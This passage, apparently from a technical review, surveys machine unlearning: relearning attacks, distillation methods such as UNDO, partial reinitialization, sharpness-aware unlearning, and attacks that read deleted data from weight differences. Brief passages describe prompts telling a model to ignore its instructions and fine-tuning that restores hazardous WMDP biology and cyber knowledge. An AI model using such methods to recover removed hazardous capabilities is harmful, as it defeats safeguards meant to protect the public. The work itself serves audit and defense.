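The reward can also increase without the network forgetting anything. ResNets normalize the output of each convolution, so doubling the weights in one convolution moves them far but barely changes the predictions. Larger weights also reduce the relative effect of each Adam step, which could make relearning look slow. Siddiqui and colleagues tested relearning at a single learning rate, 0.00001, so a search over higher rates would be a useful check.

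The noise level doesn't transfer directly to language models, because typical weight size varies so much between them. As in the noise test, a developer would have to scale the noise to each matrix and then train on enough text to repair the damage.

### Why a new student need not inherit hidden knowledge

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to train newly initialized students to match unlearned teachers.

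Suppose an unlearned teacher still stores Korean in its weights but predicts Korean text no better than chance. The student's training loss depends only on the teacher's outputs, which reveal almost nothing about Korean, so a student with random starting weights cannot learn the hidden knowledge from them. But a student that starts from the original model's weights already has that knowledge and can match the teacher by suppressing it.

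Lee and colleagues tested this with two small models trained from scratch. One had 100 million parameters and learned English and Korean, and they tried to remove the Korean. The other had 300 million parameters and learned arithmetic alongside English text, and they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. For each task they also trained a model without the unwanted material, which serves here as the retrained model.

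Lee and colleagues then used the retrained model as the teacher for two students, one starting from the original model's weights and one from random weights. Both learned to match the teacher almost exactly. When they trained both students on the forgotten material, the one that had started from the original weights relearned it quickly, while the other relearned it at about the same speed as the retrained model.

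This is strong evidence that matching a retrained model's outputs isn't enough. The two students had the same teacher and behaved almost identically, but they relearned at very different speeds because they started from different weights. The attack was also demanding, with 500 steps and ten learning rates, and the comparison used the attacker's best result at each point.

Lee and colleagues next used unlearned models as teachers, since in practice there is no retrained teacher. They produced these teachers with gradient difference, RMU or *MaxEnt*, which pushes the model toward equal probabilities for all tokens on forget text. With all three methods, a randomly initialized student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained model.

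Distillation depends on the quality of the teacher. In the language experiment, MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Assigning equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of about 256,000 would give a loss of 12.45 (calculated), so the MaxEnt teacher's outputs on Korean contained almost no information.

Gradient difference raised the Korean loss to about 35, so the teacher gave correct tokens far less probability than a random guess would. In principle, a student could learn which tokens are correct from the teacher's unusually low probabilities for them. Distillation still slowed relearning in this case.

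The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher scored only 62% on the operations it was meant to keep and still scored 6.8% on those it was meant to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student did worse because its teacher was worse.

Not all distillation methods start from random weights. UNDIAL, a rival method that Lee and colleagues tested, distills without damaging the weights first. *DUET* (2026) uses a teacher that avoids a topic only because its prompt tells it to. On 500 Harry Potter questions, telling this teacher to ignore its instructions raised its score from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the ordinary model's 40.0. The same instruction raised the distilled student's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. The student therefore resisted a change of prompt, but whether it resists further training has to be tested separately.

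### Unlearn, noise, distill

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as retraining. Lee and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

1. Unlearn the original model with an ordinary method such as MaxEnt.
2. Copy the result and mix its weights with random ones.
3. Train the damaged copy to match the undamaged unlearned model.

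The second step uses the formula

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where N is a standard random initialization, α sets how much of the old weights to give up, and β scales the noise. With both set to 1, the student starts from random weights.

Most experiments used β = 0.1, so the damage came mainly from shrinking the weights. At α = 0.6, for example, each of the student's weights shrinks to 40% of its original value, and the added noise is only 6% as large as a fresh initialization. Lee and colleagues found that β mattered much less than α and that shrinking alone could also work.

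Shrinking every weight by 60% moves the model by 60% of its norm, more than 500 times the relative change estimated for ordinary unlearning with NPO on TOFU (calculated). Distillation then moves the weights again, so an auditor would have to measure the final distance separately.

The same α had very different effects on the small models and on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters:

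| α | Share of each old weight kept | Small models | Gemma-2-2B: MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Fast relearning | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 80% | Noticeably slower relearning of Korean | – |
| 0.25 | 75% | – | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 65% | – | 0.37 |
| 0.55 | 45% | Clearly slower relearning of multiplication and division | – |
| 0.6 | 40% | Repair takes about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic | 0.25 |

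To place a model between ordinary unlearning and retraining, Lee and colleagues compute

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{retrained}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where P is performance on the forgotten task after relearning. The value is 0 if UNDO adds nothing and 1 if the model is as resistant as a retrained one. In the language experiment it rose roughly in proportion to the training spent on repair.

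At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the retrained model with 60–80% of the compute, measured in training steps. But each distillation step also runs the teacher, and a forward pass takes about a third as much computation as a full training step. With equal batch sizes, UNDO would therefore use about 80–107% as much compute as retraining (calculated), saving little or none unless the developer stores the teacher's outputs in advance.

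The reduction in labeling is more convincing. Filtering requires someone to identify unwanted text throughout the pretraining data, while UNDO needs labels only for its first step. Lee and colleagues put the labeled share at 0.01% of the pretraining data. In the language experiment, the first step used 100 batches of four documents. If all 400 documents had the maximum length, they would make up 0.04% of the data (calculated), but the share is tiny either way. The distillation text needs no labels, but the developer still needs a lot of it.

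### Distillation on WMDP

For WMDP, Lee and colleagues unlearned Gemma-2-2B with MaxEnt or RMU, shrank the weights by 25% without adding noise, and distilled. The resulting models relearned biology and cybersecurity more slowly than their teachers, but lost about five points on MMLU on average. Stronger damage wasn't an option because at α = 0.6 the repaired model scored no better than guessing (see the table above).

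Lee and colleagues attribute the shortfall to too little repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion used to pretrain Gemma. They expect a company with the original data and more computing power to do better. That is plausible given the results on small models, but nobody has shown it on a model of this size.

The small models also had an easier task. Korean made up half of the language model's training data and is easy to tell apart from English, while hazardous biology shares its vocabulary and many of its facts with ordinary biology. A teacher model that can't separate the two will pass on either some of the hazardous knowledge or some of the damage from unlearning.

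The WMDP experiments also used relearning attacks that varied the training text, its format, the sequence length and the learning rate. Some attacks first shrank the unlearned model's weights by 5%, using the same formula as UNDO. This made relearning much more effective against RepNoise, the fine-tuning defense that Deeb and Roger also broke. An auditor can add this step to an ordinary relearning test with almost no extra work.

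### Partial reinitialization at every step

UNDO damages the weights once. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, do a little damage at every training step:

$$\theta_t = \kappa\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-\kappa)N_t - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}} + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$$

Here κ is the share of each weight kept at each step, $N_t$ is a new random initialization, η is the learning rate, and c sets the strength of gradient ascent on the forget set. With κ = 0.999, 37% of each original weight would remain after 1,000 steps, ignoring gradient updates (calculated).

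Tran and Woo say that without the gradients, the weights would eventually look like a fresh initialization. That is true only if κ is 0. The small random additions partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the weights settles at

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{1+\kappa}}$$

times that of a fresh initialization, which is about 2% for κ = 0.999 (calculated). The method is therefore mostly weight decay with a little noise. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that weight decay helped, and UNDO works mainly by shrinking weights, so shrinkage may be the ingredient that all three share.

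The method's goal is to maximize *relearning convergence delay*, which adds up how far the loss on the forget set remains above its final value during relearning:

$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[L(\theta_t) - L(\theta_{\text{final}})\big]$$

The sum depends on the starting loss as well as how fast it falls. If two models halve their remaining loss at every step, but one starts with twice the loss, that model's delay is twice as long. A broken model can therefore score well, so the useful target is the retrained model's delay rather than the longest possible delay.

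Tran and Woo tested image classifiers and the image generator Stable Diffusion, but no language models. These are results for a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, after forgetting a random 30% of the training images:

| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.0% | 47.0% | 54.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 88.8% | 60.9% | 56.2% |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 91.6% | 54.7% | 54.1% |
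| Partial reinitialization with retain training | 88.1% | 50.8% | 54.0% |
| Both | 88.5% | 51.8% | 53.6% |

Partial reinitialization brought forget accuracy closest to the retrained model's. Its retain accuracy was 3.5 points lower than gradient ascent's, and combining the two methods didn't help. The classifiers with partial reinitialization also had high relearning delays.

In Stable Diffusion, unlike in the classifiers, partial reinitialization made relearning slightly faster. Adding it to an existing unlearning method cut the share of nude images from 0.41 to 0.22, but also lowered the relearning delay from 538 to 524. Adding it to a second method lowered the delay from 530 to 525. Tran and Woo attribute the faster relearning to the Adam optimizer, which they had to use in place of plain gradient descent. Language models usually train with AdamW, a close relative of Adam, so the classifier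 results are a poor guide to how partial reinitialization would work on them.

### Forgetting that survives small weight changes

Sharpness-aware unlearning doesn't try to move the model far. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, look for weights where the model still forgets after the worst small change an attacker could make:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

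Here a low $L_{\text{forget}}$ means good forgetting, δ is the attacker's change to the weights, ρ limits its length, and λ sets the importance of the retain loss. Finding the worst δ exactly would be expensive, so they treat the loss as a straight slope near θ. The worst change then points along the gradient:

$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{forget}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{forget}}\|}, \qquad L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta^*) \approx L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla L_{\text{forget}}\|$$

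The last term penalizes steep slopes. At each step, the developer computes the gradient of the forget loss, moves the weights by δ\*, computes the gradient again there, and uses this second gradient to update the original weights. This technique, *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), was already used to make ordinary models generalize better.

Fan and colleagues combined NPO with SAM and with four other ways of smoothing the loss. *Random smoothing* averages the forget loss over random noise added to the weights. Unlike weight distortion, it doesn't leave the noise in the weights. *Weight averaging* combines several checkpoints from training. Of the other two methods, one penalizes the gradient and the other penalizes its rate of change.

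These are results for Zephyr on WMDP biology, in percent. The relearning data consisted of 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set.

| Method | MMLU | Biology before relearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| With SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 |
| With random smoothing | 41 | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
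| With curvature penalty | 43 | 25 | 38 | 56 | 57 | 48 |
| With gradient penalty | 45 | 27 | 39 | 56 | 57 | 57 |
| With weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 57 |

SAM slowed relearning the most and lowered the model's MMLU score by two points, but relearning on 60 examples for one epoch still brought accuracy back to 55%. NPO without smoothing had already done most of the damage to general knowledge, since Zephyr scores about 58% on MMLU before unlearning.

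Fan and colleagues also found that SAM helped when the relearning data were news, math problems or movie reviews, and when the unlearning method was gradient difference or RMU instead of NPO. RMU kept MMLU at about 57% but was less robust than NPO with SAM. They attribute the lower robustness to RMU training only three layers, while the attacker can train all of them. SAM also helped on MUSE, where verbatim text came back more readily than answers to questions. Adversarial prompts no longer restored the WMDP answers after unlearning with SAM or random smoothing.

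Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01. They found little benefit at 0.001, and 0.1 interfered with unlearning. In a model with 7 billion weights, a change of length 0.01 averages about 0.0000001 per weight. One AdamW step at a learning rate of 0.00001 can be about 85 times as long. Both figures are calculated.

A relearning attack therefore moves the weights out of the protected region almost immediately. SAM's benefit must come from the loss staying fairly flat beyond that region, which the formula doesn't guarantee. A perturbation this small can also disappear in bf16 rounding, so a developer should check that the code actually changes the weights.

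### Costs and comparisons on the same tasks

The methods differ most in the data and computation they need:

| Method | What the developer has to choose | Data | Computation | Reported loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight noise, then retain training | Noise level | Retain set | Close to retraining in the image experiments | Among the lowest test accuracies |
| Distance reward | Strength of the reward | Retain set | The same | Among the lowest test accuracies |
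| Midpoint barrier | Weight and cap of the barrier term | Retain and forget sets | The same | No separate figure |
| UNDO | α, β and how long to distill | Small forget and retain sets, large unlabeled corpus | 60–80% of the steps of retraining at its strongest | About five MMLU points on Gemma |
| Partial reinitialization | κ and c | Retain and forget sets | One unlearning run | About five points of retain accuracy compared with retraining |
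| SAM | ρ | Retain and forget sets | An extra forget-set gradient at each step | Two MMLU points beyond NPO |

The first three methods saved little time in Siddiqui and colleagues' tests. Training the original image classifier took about 3 hours and unlearning took about 2.5, so retraining would have been almost as fast. TAR took about 9 hours. Unlearning would save more time on a large language model, because pretraining takes far longer than any fine-tune, but the retain training would cover a much smaller part of what the model had learned.

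Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with SAM, RepNoise and UNDIAL on their language and arithmetic tasks. SAM and RepNoise lost much of their resistance as the attack grew from 40 to 500 steps, while UNDO was more resistant at every attack strength. Unlike the others, UNDO also used a large part of the pretraining data for repair, so the comparison doesn't show which method is best for a fixed budget. On WMDP, where Lee and colleagues had the resources for only brief distillation, UNDO's trade-off between forgetting and utility was similar to that of competing methods.

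Comparisons involving TAR also depend on the experimental setup. The 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that NPO with SAM matches TAR's robustness, although training with TAR takes much more computation. In the image classifiers, TAR added no resistance. In the time they spent, Lee and colleagues couldn't find settings for TAR that kept Gemma usable, so they left it out of their comparison.

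*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* suggests why SAM may fail against longer attacks. It found that SAM, like ordinary unlearning, separates forget text from retain text mainly along the dominant directions of the activations, and that relearning reverses changes along those directions first.

A search found no study that compares distance rewards, distillation and SAM on the same language model. A fair comparison would give each method the same compute, tune each to the same utility, and attack each at a range of learning rates. It would also need a retrained model as a control, so a small model trained from scratch would be more informative than Gemma or Zephyr.

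## What the weight difference reveals about the forgotten data

Anyone with both checkpoints can subtract one from the other, not only an auditor. If a developer publishes a model, removes some data on request and publishes the result, everyone who kept the first download can make the comparison. Derived copies also keep the old version in circulation. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B were available for download in July 2025. Releasing the unlearned model can therefore draw attention to the data the developer wanted to remove.

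### Why the difference points to the deleted data

The simplest case is one step of gradient ascent on one deleted example $x_f$, with learning rate η:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}} = \eta\,\nabla L(x_f;\,\theta_{\text{original}})$$

The update is the deleted example's gradient times a constant, so someone who has the original model can compute the gradient for any candidate text and check whether it points the same way as the update. For the deleted text, the cosine similarity between the two is exactly 1.

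Real unlearning blurs the match. AdamW's first step keeps little more than the signs of the gradient's entries, which lowers the cosine to about 0.8 if the entries follow a normal distribution (calculated). Later steps start from changed weights. A retain loss also mixes in gradients from other data, as Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, show with the approximation

$$\Delta \approx \eta\,(\alpha\,g_f - g_r)$$

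where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients on forget and retain data and α is the weight of the forget term. They argue that an update leaks more when the forget examples have large gradients and the unlearned weights stay close to the original ones.

Checking a candidate text is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one, but the embeddings can reveal some words. If the model has separate input and output embedding matrices and the developer trained the embeddings, the changed rows of the input matrix show which tokens appeared in the unlearning run, apart from small changes due to weight decay. They don't show the order of the tokens, or which came from the forget text and which from the retain text.

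### What a second model adds, even after exact retraining

Comparing the original model with the unlearned one can reveal which part of the training data someone wanted removed. A person who has only the original doesn't know this, even though that model already contains the deleted data. Deleting 1% of TOFU, for example, singles out two of its 200 authors.

The second model can also make extraction more accurate. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Breaking the Gold Standard* (later retitled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*) with exact retraining, which should leave no trace of the deleted data. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) and Llama-2-7B on three datasets, then returned to the pretrained weights and fine-tuned again without a tenth of the data.

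The attacker knows the start of a deleted passage (in TOFU, the question) and wants the rest. The attack favors tokens that the original model finds likely and the retrained model finds less likely. It compares output probabilities rather than weights, so someone who had saved probabilities from an earlier online service could run it too. These are the percentages of deleted passages that each approach completed:

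| Data | Model | Retrained model alone | Original model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| MUSE news | Llama-2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU | Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| WMDP biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| WMDP biology papers | Llama-2-7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

A passage counts as complete if all its missing words appear in the output in the right order, even with other words in between.

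An attacker could extract almost none of the forgotten data from the retrained model alone, so it would pass an ordinary extraction test. Combining it with the original model helped the attacker in every case. The success rate more than doubled for Phi-1.5 on two datasets and rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points for Llama. On simulated patient records, the success rate rose from 14% to 21%. The size of the forget set made little difference, but the gain was smaller when the original model had trained longer and memorized more.

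The experiment lacks a control that compares the original model with the public pretrained model, which was not fine-tuned on the deleted passages either. An attacker could make this comparison without the retrained release. If it works just as well, the retrained release adds less than it appears to from the table. Wu and colleagues leave the use of public models to future work.

Exact retraining leaked more deleted data than approximate unlearning. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, the attack completed 12.0% of deleted passages after exact retraining, 9.0% after gradient difference and 7.3% after plain gradient ascent, compared with 7.0% for the original model alone. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the damage from approximate unlearning, which makes the unlearned model differ from the original in ways unrelated to the deleted data. However, they also gave the difference between the models more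 weight in the attack on exact retraining, which may explain part of the gap.

These results don't show that exact retraining leaks information about the forgotten data through the weights. Most of the weight difference probably comes from rerunning the training, so it may be harder to infer anything about that data from the weight difference than from the outputs.

### What researchers have read from language model weights

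Zhong and Raghunathan found traces of the forgotten topic in the weights of three published models. They decomposed the weight difference between each model and its base version, and took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer. They then recorded how strongly ordinary conversations activate each direction, and flagged any conversation whose activations fell outside that range. The method requires no forget data.

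| Unlearned model | Conversations on the forgotten topic flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter model, fine-tuned on altered text | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Zephyr with RMU | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Circuit Breakers model | 95.4% | 0.9% |

They also ran the method without specifying a topic in advance, by reading the conversations with the most extreme activations. For the Harry Potter model, many were about Harry Potter. The method can reveal a topic this way only if the topic comes up in the conversations.

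Changing the activations along the same directions restored 77% of Zephyr's performance on the WMDP biology questions and 39% on the cybersecurity questions. These are presumably shares of the accuracy that unlearning removed, since 39% of the original cybersecurity score would be worse than guessing. The method worked least well on the Harry Potter model, although its topic was easy to detect.

Recovering the text itself is harder. Image attacks adjust a trial image little by little until its gradient matches the update, but text consists of separate tokens, which can't change gradually. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore search a public collection for passages whose gradients together point in the direction of the weight difference, instead of generating text.

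The experiments used ordinary fine-tuned models. For a news classifier, training on 1,000 selected passages gave 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the real data. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on web documents, the selected text lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 3.3 to 2.3, close to the 2.0 reached with the real data. The selected text therefore had a similar training effect, but the method did not recover the training text itself, because the selected text was hardly more similar to the real text than random passages were (a distance of 1.329 compared with 1.331).

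In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes. In two proof-of-concept tests, models with the adapter accurately described their hidden behaviors and newly learned knowledge. Neither test involved unlearning.

A limited search found no study that reconstructs forgotten passages word for word from a language model's weight difference alone. The evidence so far suggests that the difference can reveal the topic of the forgotten data, and possibly whether a suspected text was part of it.

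### Hiding the difference with symmetries

Many sets of weights compute the same function. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 3, replaces negative results with zero and multiplies the result by 4. If the two weights become 6 and 2, every output stays the same, but the weights have moved a Euclidean distance of about 3.6. In Llama models, doubling a row of an MLP's up matrix and halving the matching column of its down matrix likewise leaves the output unchanged.

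WARP uses such moves to hide the forget gradient. During unlearning, it looks for new weights θ′ that minimize

$$\sum_{x \in \text{forget}} \|\nabla L(x;\theta')\|^2 - \beta\,\|\theta' - \theta\|^2$$

while keeping the retain loss almost constant. The first term reduces the gradients on the forget set, and the second rewards distance from the current weights. One version rescales neurons as in the example. Another moves weights only in directions that the retain inputs hardly use, so it preserves the outputs on retain data but not necessarily on everything else.

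Maheri and colleagues tested only image models, on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, and leave language models to future work. The table gives the chance that a membership attack ranks a forgotten image above a new one, so 0.5 is guessing. The results are for CIFAR-10:

| Unlearning method | Outputs only: without, with WARP | Weights of both models: without, with WARP | Change in test accuracy |
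|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent with a retain loss) | 0.545, 0.516 | 0.642, 0.614 | −1.1 points |
| SCRUB | 0.543, 0.526 | 0.700, 0.657 | −0.2 |
| PGU (ascent steered away from retain gradients) | 0.636, 0.631 | 0.659, 0.533 | +0.4 |
| SalUn (trains selected weights) | 0.572, 0.565 | 0.721, 0.705 | +0.1 |
| SRF-ON (adjusts the update to protect retain data) | 0.509, 0.506 | 0.670, 0.629 | −0.3 |
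| BadTeacher (copies a deliberately bad teacher) | 0.725, 0.661 | 0.938, 0.907 | +0.2 |

SRF-ON looked almost perfectly private to an attacker who saw only outputs, but not to one who had both models, so an audit should include the weights.

WARP helped every method, usually by a modest amount. According to the abstract, it cut the advantage of the attack on the weights by up to 92%. The reductions calculated from the scores in the table are 79% for PGU, the best case, and between 7% and 24% for the other five methods.

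The reconstruction attack was meant to recover one forgotten ImageNet image from the weight difference and the image's label. It first filtered out directions in the weight difference that the retain data had probably caused. WARP raised the mean squared pixel error from 0.10 to 0.21. Even the error of 0.10 without WARP means that a typical pixel was off by about a third of the full brightness range (calculated), so the attack recovered a rough likeness at best.

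A stronger attacker, who knew about the rescaling and searched for the scales along with the image, did better when the scales stayed close to 1. That advantage disappeared as the scales became more varied. On a language model, an attacker might be able to estimate the scales more simply, by dividing the new weights by the old ones. Unlearning often changes the weights by only about 0.1%, so if rescaling had doubled a whole row, the ratios would be very close to 2. Someone should test WARP against an attacker who first estimates the scales this way.

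A symmetry that leaves all outputs unchanged also can't stop an attack that compares outputs, such as the one on exact retraining.

### Does a larger update leak less?

A small update contains little besides the effect of the forget set, and a low-rank update concentrates that effect in a few directions. A larger update could hide the effect better, but only if the extra change is unrelated to the forget set, because scaling up the same update leaves its direction unchanged. The larger update might also reduce the model's utility.

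If the unrelated part is random and k times as long as the part due to the forget set, the cosine between the whole update and the forget gradient is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

Take a 1-billion-parameter Llama unlearned with NPO and add noise a tenth as large as its weights, which Qwen2.5-14B tolerated in the earlier noise test. The noise is about 90 times as long as the update, which leaves a cosine of up to 0.011. A random direction in so many dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.00003, so the right text could still stand out by a factor of nearly 400. (These figures are calculated for a perfectly matching gradient. Real gradients match less well, and similar texts have similar gradients, so telling the deleted text from a close imitation would be much harder.)

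A limited search found no study that varies the size or rank of an unlearning update in a language model and measures how much an attacker can learn from it. The three models that Zhong and Raghunathan examined show no simple pattern. The topic unlearned with RMU was the hardest to detect, even though RMU changes only a few layers. But the models also differed in method and topic, so the number of layers changed may not be the reason.

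The nearest measurements concern privacy and accuracy. With NegGrad+ on images, Maheri and colleagues found that settings with higher accuracy usually had lower privacy, and that WARP improved privacy at nearly every level of accuracy. WARP changes both the distance and the forget gradients, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance. Adding ordinary noise during unlearning protected privacy less well at nearly the same test accuracy of about 80%, with the attack on outputs scoring 0.650, compared with 0.516 for NegGrad+ and WARP.

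Wu and colleagues tried noisy training on Phi-1.5. Large amounts of noise removed most of the advantage of having both models, but also lowered performance on the retain set almost to the pretrained model's level.

### Choices for a publisher of checkpoints

The safest choice is to unlearn before the first release, so that only the developer has the weights from both before and after. This works for hazardous knowledge that the developer can identify in advance, but not for deletion requests that arrive later.

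After a release, the developer can withdraw the earlier checkpoint, which prevents new downloads from the official source but doesn't affect existing copies. An attacker also doesn't always need the earlier model. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) identified forgotten subjects from the unlearned model's refusals alone.

A developer can also combine the deletion with other training, so that the difference reflects more than the forget set. But when Wu and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated data as they had deleted, extraction with both models fell only slightly. They compared the models' outputs, so the effect on what someone can learn from the weights is unknown.

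Symmetry moves might hide the weight difference, but they would also mislead an auditor. A developer could rescale a model that has forgotten nothing, and its weights would seem to have changed a lot. The auditor should therefore ask for the checkpoint from before any such move, or at least check whether whole rows have changed by a constant factor.

A company that offers its model only through an online service can withhold the weights and output probabilities, which blocks the attacks that depend on them. A publisher that will have two open versions available can run the paired extraction test before the second release and compare the result with extraction from the earlier model and from the public base model.
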